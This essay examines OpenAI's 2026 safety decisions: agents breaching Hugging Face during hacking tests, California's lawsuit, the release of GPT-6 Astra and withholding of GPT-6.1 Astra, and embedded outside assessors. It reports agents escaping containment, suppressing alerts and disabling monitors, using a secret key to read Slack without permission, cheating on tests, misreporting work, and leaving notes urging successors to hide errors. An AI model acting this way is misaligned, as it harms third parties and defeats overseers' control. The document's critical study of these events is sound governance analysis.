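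The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the closest thing to a safety approval in OpenAI's account. OpenAI had reasons for it, since responders had repaired the known weaknesses and reported one of them to the software's maker. But the repairs addressed only the route the agents had used, not why they were looking for one, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

The responders were dealing with what looked like an ordinary security problem, and they did not know that another team had seen similar behaviour from the agents in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

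The decision does badly on most of the six questions. OpenAI has not pointed to a rule set in advance for which behaviour would end a test, and even after a model gained administrator-level control of an internal service, OpenAI stopped the tests for only two days. The best-informed challenge apparently never reached the people deciding, whom OpenAI describes only as responders, on-call staff and leaders. OpenAI did use its power to refuse after the attack, when it shut down the prototype, locked away its weights and stopped related training.

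### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They spent six days at the company and received more than 1,000 records of individual agents' work. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000.

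The investigation gives outsiders good evidence about the agents' behaviour but very little about OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned improvements were out of scope. As a result, nobody independent has published an account of what happened to the May observation or why the tests resumed. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, although METR wrote that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

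METR also acknowledged that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting choices, but they stood by their conclusions.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office had already obtained safety commitments from the company during its restructuring in 2025. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first brought by a state over the cyberattacks.

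It claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, which focuses on catastrophes. A practical advantage of the older laws is that the state need not show a danger on that scale.

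In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but in fact removed protections, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

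OpenAI's own documents support parts of this account, including the missing monitors and the early warnings. They don't establish that its public statements were misleading when it made them, or that it broke a particular policy. The state also claims that OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert on 19 July led the company to contact Hugging Face.

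The allegation about internal policies resembles the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards OpenAI requires for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI could argue that a prototype used by a few employees was not deployed on a large scale, but the number of employees may be the wrong measure, since METR reports that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

Much of the publicity has concerned the complaint's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list of the cases, outsiders can't tell how many were trivial or how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face. Knowing the number of test runs would also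 help, since 80 failures in 1,000 runs would be a far higher rate than 80 in 10 million.

The state blames OpenAI for the lack of such details. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by responding this way.

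OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. His reply did not address whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate. Similar problems at other companies would not make those assurances accurate, though they may bear on what counts as reasonable care.

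Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No court had ruled on any of them when the suit was reported.

### Answering for an assurance in court

A company chooses which questions to answer in a system card, but in a lawsuit the state can seek internal policies, security logs and messages, and question employees under oath. It can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew at the time. The observation from May could matter a great deal, because an assurance that testing is secure looks much worse if employees had already seen agents reach the internet. OpenAI may answer that the people who gave the assurances believed them.

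The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a developer that never tests a model without safeguards cannot know how strong they need to be. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI could have run the same tests with better isolation and monitoring. The improvements it has made since July suggest that it could have, although the need for them may have been less obvious before the accident.

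The court is a forum in Bovens's sense. The state is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though it could count violations differently. An order on how OpenAI may test its models would matter more, because the company would then have to satisfy someone outside the company before a test began.

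One of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee is supposed to oversee safety at the company. The case could therefore show whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

The lawsuit could also make companies more secretive, since the state relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions. Lawyers may advise other developers to write less down and publish less after an incident. But voluntary disclosure was already not working well. Reuters reports that AI companies often revealed such escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it favours openness "even when significance is uncertain". Its dispute with California over records will be an early sign of how far that commitment goes.

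### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors to run on all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff had an alert and advised that the test could continue. Under the new rule, a severe alert would have paused the test unless staff could show that nothing was wrong. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing what kind of behaviour to look for.

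Monitoring also has limits as a safeguard. According to the Associated Press, the lawsuit cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The 30-minute rule does not take effect if an agent suppresses the alert that would trigger it.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It promises to test models for misalignment throughout their development, including models it uses only internally. For training runs, it promises thresholds that determine whether misbehaviour leads to immediate containment, a correction during training or a correction before the next run. OpenAI has not committed in either of its August reports to keeping a model out of internal use if it fails an alignment test. That commitment would turn the tests into an approval that staff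 could refuse to give.

Anthropic has used something closer to such a checkpoint, though a short one. Charnock and colleagues report that it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misalignment before deploying it widely inside the company.

### Safety cases for training runs

A large training run needs its own approval because a model can become dangerous during training and may cause harm before a committee reviews the finished version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by 19 August OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A week later, the company said it was running smaller experiments to gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead.

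A safety case would be a natural way to present such evidence. The developer would have to argue before the run that it would stay contained, using results from smaller runs and tests of the isolation and monitoring. This would also partly answer Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases focus on the moment of release.

One finding from OpenAI's investigation could defeat such a safety case. In a training run that contributed to the prototype, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the rate of serious incidents, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed the run after the attack. A safety case could have set a limit on serious incidents beforehand and required staff to stop the run if the model exceeded it.

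If OpenAI followed its normal procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would review the case and the chief executive or a designate would approve it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee could ask to see it. All these readers belong to OpenAI or its parent, and the procedure gives no outsider the right to read the case before training starts. OpenAI could share the case with an outside assessor in confidence, since much of it would concern security measures and unreleased research.

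### What developers must disclose about internal use

The law already covers some of these decisions. The framework that SB 53 requires must address extensive internal use and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries every quarter. In its framework for the law, OpenAI applies its procedures to internally deployed models only "in some cases", when a model might get around the company's oversight. The prototype did get around it, but the wording leaves OpenAI some discretion over which internal models qualify.

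Europe's Code of Practice requires developers to describe in a model report how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose or make public. They propose four kinds of information, each of which would have been relevant before July.

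| Subject | What Charnock and colleagues want disclosed | What it could have revealed at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how well they do AI research | A prototype trained to be unusually persistent |
| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work people review | Agents working for long periods on tasks no model had solved |
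| Safeguards | What protections exist and how the developer has tested them | Reasoning monitors that did not cover the hacking tests |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and planned responses to worrying behaviour | Unclear rules on when to stop a test |

Charnock and colleagues want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would receive a general summary, while regulators and trusted assessors would receive the sensitive details. Limiting the details in this way should address most fears about helping attackers or competitors. Admitting to weak safeguards would still be embarrassing, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a company might examine its own practices less closely to avoid reporting what it finds. They also acknowledge that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models and the systems around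 them.

The attack exposes a gap in their proposal, which covers models that do important work for the company, such as research or writing code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and the first warning signs came from training. A developer could report fully on the models its staff rely on and leave out a prototype that only a few researchers use. To cover such a prototype, the reports would have to include training runs and tests in which a model has access to tools, even if the company has not yet given it any work.

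## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model released, one withheld

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September it announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

OpenAI published a very long system card for GPT-6 Astra, full of test results, but never stated how good the safeguards had to be. The public explanation for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra comes mainly from one official's remarks to journalists. Even so, the decision to withhold that model is better evidence that OpenAI's approval process can end in a refusal.

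### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still called the evidence preliminary.

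On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same post, it concluded that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for a release, which followed two days later. The public therefore learned of the Critical rating at the same time as OpenAI's judgment that Astra was safe enough to release.

The order matters because OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It is debatable whether that duty already applied in August, when the company had doubts but no firm rating. OpenAI acted partly as if it did. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release and held back some larger training runs, but continued smaller work under stricter controls. By the time it rated the model Critical, which clearly triggers the duty, it had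 finished preparing the safeguards. Outsiders cannot measure the delay because OpenAI did not say when it had originally planned to release the model.

### The evidence that Astra crossed the threshold

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra defences that make flaws difficult to exploit.

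The best evidence comes from two experiments by OpenAI's own security experts, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of the core of an operating system, along with common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer Astra away from dead ends.

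Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official version that the public uses. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra got from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours.

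The standard benchmarks are harder to interpret. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and used that to break in instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best success rate on that test was 31.5 percent, and it found and used two zero-day flaws during the test.

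The security company Irregular also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have kept Astra at High, since one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems and Irregular's results could have supported a lower rating. In February it had interpreted its framework in its own favour when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so it deserves credit for reading the threshold cautiously this time. However, the Critical rating restricted OpenAI less than its name suggests, because it came with permission to release the model.

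### The case that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI's framework does not demand that a release be free of risk, only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The company's argument starts from two ways Astra could cause such harm. A malicious user could use it to attack well-defended systems, or Astra could attack something without being asked. The disasters OpenAI considered include a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For both misuse and unprompted attacks, OpenAI relies on several protections, so that a single failure should not be enough to cause a disaster.

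| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Astra refuses dangerous requests | It refused 91.5 percent of requests in jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol | The prompts were designed to defeat earlier models |
| Separate monitors block harmful answers that Astra would give | Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks |
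| Only vetted users receive the advanced functions | Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved building a demonstration attack by default, and 92 percent with special access | Someone can steal or misuse a vetted account |
| Astra does not attack systems on its own initiative | It never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of runs | The test used only two planted targets |
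| A further monitor stops Astra if it misbehaves | The monitor reads its reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation | It works alongside the agent, so harm can occur first |

The refusal rate measures Astra alone, without the monitors, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 percent (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and the monitors should stop many that get past the model. But the calculation shows why a 91.5 percent refusal rate is not enough to support the argument without the other layers.

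The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also less impressive than it looks, because other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, which OpenAI says it expected to do badly. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

An improvement over the previous model also does not show that the risk is low enough. The share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, about a fifth of the earlier rate, but Astra is also much better at hacking. If each successful jailbreak of Astra could do five times as much damage, and attackers tried equally often, the expected harm from this route would be about the same as before.

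OpenAI gives less evidence about the monitors than it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, when it reported how many hours its testers worked and how many universal jailbreaks they found. For Astra, OpenAI reports that part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time and that it found and addressed "additional jailbreaks", but it doesn't say how many.

Limited access fills some of this gap. Defenders need working demonstrations of attacks to find out which flaws are urgent, but by default Astra refuses most requests to build them. Vetted defenders can build them through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which requires extra account security and started with a small group. As with Gemini 4 Argon, jailbreak tests don't measure the risk from these users.

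### Whether Astra stays within its task

To test whether Astra would cheat on its own initiative, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face in July, and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding infrastructure. Attacking this target counted as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked it in 56 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the problems without cheating.

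OpenAI says it built no training exercises to imitate this trap, which makes the result more meaningful. It also warns that a rate of zero in one unusual test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, and it expanded on this point six days after the release.

Other tests found failures. When simulated office work presented a warning or an access restriction, Astra looked for a way around it in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used simulated tools to replay 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat system, without asking permission.

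The UK AI Security Institute found that in simulated hacking tests Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

That admission matters most for the last step of the argument. The monitor is supposed to catch Astra when its training fails, so it must work when Astra is behaving badly. OpenAI answers that good alignment is the main protection and the monitor only a second one. This is reasonable if the alignment tests are reliable, but Astra often recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaved well because it noticed the test could also write less revealing reasoning when it noticed the monitor, and both protections would then fail.

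### A pass mark for the danger and none for the protection

OpenAI doesn't say what score on any of these tests would have been too poor for a release. It does publish thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology. On one set of virology questions, for example, Astra scored 56 percent, against an "indicative threshold" of 31 percent, which is about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests for the High level and on none of the four current tests for Critical. Readers can compare the results with these thresholds, even if they think the thresholds are too high or too low.

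Nothing similar exists for the safeguards. OpenAI might have released Astra if it had refused 85 percent of the hacking requests, or 75 percent. The one clue is GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model which OpenAI released on 22 September and which refused 79.8 percent on the same test. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol only High in cybersecurity, so a lower rate could be acceptable for that model. But the company did not explain how much the required rate should rise with the danger.

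A fixed pass mark has drawbacks, partly because scores can change when a test is updated. One test measures whether models obey a second model that blocks unsafe commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs in the original version and 7.3 percent in a slightly updated version later that month. A company that promised a particular score could end up arguing about versions of the test. A sensible mark also depends on the other protections in place, as Anthropic argued about ASL-3.

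OpenAI could address both difficulties by setting the pass mark for one version of a test shortly before running it, or by setting a condition for the whole set of safeguards. Under the second option, it could promise not to release a Critical model while any known jailbreak exceeds a given severity. It already rates jailbreaks by how many forbidden requests they get the model to fulfill and how much of the model's hacking skill remains when they are used. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make such promises easier to compare between companies.

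In April 2025, long before Astra, the forum article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards at the High level. The framework did not define the standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and the system card does not define it either. OpenAI therefore had a threshold for danger years before Astra, but it seems to have worked out the standard of protection while developing the model.

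OpenAI comes closest to setting a condition for refusing a future model when it writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations. It does not state the limit. If it recorded the limit now, even in a dated, confidential document, it could later show that the next model's results had not influenced the choice of limit.

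OpenAI also now requires models to pass "blocking" alignment tests before employees can use them internally, and it restricts that use for an initial period. This closes a gap that remained in its August reports on the Hugging Face incident. Again, OpenAI has not published which test results would block a model.

### One sentence about the decision

OpenAI describes the final decision in one sentence of the system card. It writes that a Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI keeps the report internal because it contains details that could help attackers.

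This leaves out what the group recommended. If the group first asked for further tests or stronger protection and OpenAI then provided them, that would be some of the best evidence that the review mattered. OpenAI could publish that fact without revealing any weakness in the safeguards.

OpenAI used the same sentence, with the names changed, to describe the approval of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Those were easier decisions, since neither model was Critical and GPT-6 Sol was about as good at hacking as a model already in use. Readers can't tell from the published accounts whether the reviewers debated Astra for longer than the other two.

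The card attributes the approval only to OpenAI's leadership, which under the framework means the chief executive or a designate. It records no dissent and no conditions on the approval. It also does not mention the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, so readers cannot tell from it whether the committee examined the case or when it received the evidence.

OpenAI was still carrying out a new wave of attacks on the safeguards when it declared them sufficient on 1 September, which also raises the question of how open the decision still was. It reported on these tests in the system card two days later. The company may already have had enough evidence, and it is sensible to keep testing until the last day and afterwards. But if the final tests had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to retract a public conclusion to act on it.

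Still, outsiders can examine this approval far more closely than most. OpenAI published many unfavourable results on the day of the release, including the decline in monitorability, so much of the evidence against the decision is in the company's own document. OpenAI also keeps a dated list of corrections to the card.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. CNBC also confirmed the decision. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI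 scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

Most of the detail comes from an interview Jain gave The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by the Greek news site Reporter. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. But it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

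GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", in Jain's terms, but worse at staying within its limits. Jain described a trade-off that may explain this. Users dislike an agent that gives up at the first obstacle, so developers train models to persist, but some obstacles are restrictions that the model should respect.

These accounts contain no test scores and do not identify who made the decision. Jain explained the decision, but that does not establish that Jain's team had final authority over it or that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the model.

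It is also unclear what will happen to the model. OpenAI intended to focus on the safety of future models, according to Reporter, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon. In these reports, the company did not make clear whether its staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but applied the "extremely high bar" to models for users. The Hugging Face incident makes this distinction harder to defend.

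### How much one refusal proves

OpenAI withheld a nearly finished product shortly before its planned launch and gave safety as the reason. This is the company's clearest positive answer so far to the sixth question, whether the power to refuse has ever changed a release. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise, made after an update that made GPT-4o flattering, to treat deception and unreliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

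How much more the case proves depends on whether executives wanted to launch the model, and OpenAI would have made the same announcement either way. If they did, and a safety team persuaded or overruled them, then a safety team's challenge to a release can succeed at OpenAI. If the executives were themselves dissatisfied with the model, the case shows only that they do not release everything they build.

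The faults of GPT-6.1 Astra also made it a worse product. A business that lets an agent work on its code wants to know what the agent has done, and will stop paying for one that misreports its work. OpenAI's commercial interests were therefore roughly aligned with safety. The GPT-4o update was a harder test of the approval process because trial users liked the model, and in that case OpenAI released it. A similar case today, in which customers want a model that endangers other people, would show more about how strong the approval process is.

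OpenAI probably gave up less by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have by withholding GPT-6 Astra. It had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks and had just added two smaller models, so it gave up an improvement but kept its main product. Anthropic gave up more by holding back Mythos. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed a call to slow down development earlier in September. The company might therefore decide differently under other conditions, though none of this makes the refusal insincere.

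OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding it worse aligned than GPT-6 Astra. The two decisions suggest a possible rule that no model may be worse aligned than its predecessor, though OpenAI has not said that it follows one. An advantage of such a rule is that the predecessor's scores are known in advance. But under it, OpenAI could approve a dangerous model because the previous one was even less reliable, or block a model that is safer than most of those on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had considered good enough for customers.

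The rule would also not account for growth in models' abilities. A model that can work alone for longer and break into more systems needs to stay within its limits more reliably than its predecessor, so matching its predecessor's score might not be enough.

### Why a refusal comes with fewer reasons

Under both California's law and OpenAI's framework, most duties to explain a decision begin when a company releases a model. A company that withholds a model has no customers who need a system card for it, and few people demand an explanation because withholding looks like the safe choice.

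OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep the details private. Test results could show competitors which training methods had gone wrong. A description of how the model tried to use outside services might expose those services' weaknesses. State officials who were already questioning the company could use its admissions against it. OpenAI might also want to repair the model and release it under another name, and outsiders could use a published failing score to hold the company accountable.

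That number is what makes a refusal valuable to outsiders. A system card for a released model contains only scores that were good enough, so comparing them with a rejected model's scores would help narrow down where the company draws the line. GPT-6 Astra ignored warnings in 19 percent of runs, and OpenAI released it. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done so in 30 percent of runs, to take an invented figure, and OpenAI had withheld it for that reason, readers would know that OpenAI's limit on that test lay between 19 and 30 percent.

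Such an explanation could fit on a page. It would list the tests that counted against the model, its scores beside those of GPT-6 Astra, the date of the decision and the name of the person who made it. OpenAI already publishes scores for honesty and for staying within scope for the models it releases, so publishing them for a rejected model should give attackers little new help.

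## Outside assessors, auditors and government testers

A developer can show an outsider a failed test that it does not want to publish. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models and training from inside the company. It had already signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors. Illinois has passed a law that will require audits from 2028. Government testers in the United States and Britain also examine some models before release.

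No outsider in these arrangements is known to have the power to stop a release. To be useful, outsiders have to find something the company missed or kept quiet and tell somebody who can act on it. How well they can do this depends on who chooses them, what they can see and whom they may tell.

### The pledge of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as calling this "employee-like access". These evaluators are called "embedded" because they work inside the company, where they can study training and internal use as well as the finished product.

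Apollo Research made the case for this later that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo thinks this is too late, because a model may escape its developer's control during internal use. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

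The Hugging Face incident supports the first two points, because a tester who examined only finished products would not have seen the prototype or the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

Employee-level access is a high standard, because employees can read old discussions, ask a colleague what a strange result meant, and follow a lead without negotiating a new agreement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

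OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past results and safety case documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly resist control | Selected models, training data, code and flagged behaviour | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to |
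| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its behaviour | One selected run |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### Transluce checks the tests

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). Its findings will bear directly on release decisions, since OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra partly because it did well on alignment tests, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse. If the tests don't detect some kind of deception, a good score is a poor reason to approve a model.

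Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms under which Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They will be able to read the raw reasoning of the models they assess, examine many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and run some of their own tests. At least one of the models is for internal use only.

OpenAI reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce accepts no payment, which removes the most obvious financial reason to please OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because both intend to arrange a longer assessment in early 2027.

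Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the removals seriously affected its conclusions. It also plans to publish a list of the access it requested, with OpenAI's answers. Even if the report contained few surprises, the list would be useful because it would show readers what access an outside assessor wanted but did not get.

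The stricter limit is that Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model deceived its users, the public report would leave this out. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

The committee can stop a release, so Transluce could contribute to a refusal without having a veto, much like the public auditors in Bovens's example. But outsiders would struggle to find out whether Transluce had contributed, because the committee rarely explains its decisions.

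The second assessment may reveal more about approvals because, unlike the first pilot, which can establish whether a test is sound, it is meant to examine how OpenAI uses the results. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi, describes plans for about eight weeks of work, access to more models, and information on how test results affect release decisions.

### Apollo and the statements OpenAI must confirm

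Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. An earlier OpenAI finding gives some reason to look for this. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

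The pilot tests four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Safety cases contain claims like these, and evidence can refute them. For example, one confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third claim.

Apollo will have access to relevant code, data and training results, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also question versions of a model saved partway through training. This access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, or that would endanger security or reveal intellectual property. According to UA.News, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

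OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports.

Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms that thezvi quotes.

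Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days during a training run. If Apollo has access to the monitoring records, it can look for a gap and, subject to redaction, publish the finding if there is one. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal but not what the engineer said, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI declined to confirm a mistaken rumour or an embarrassing fact.

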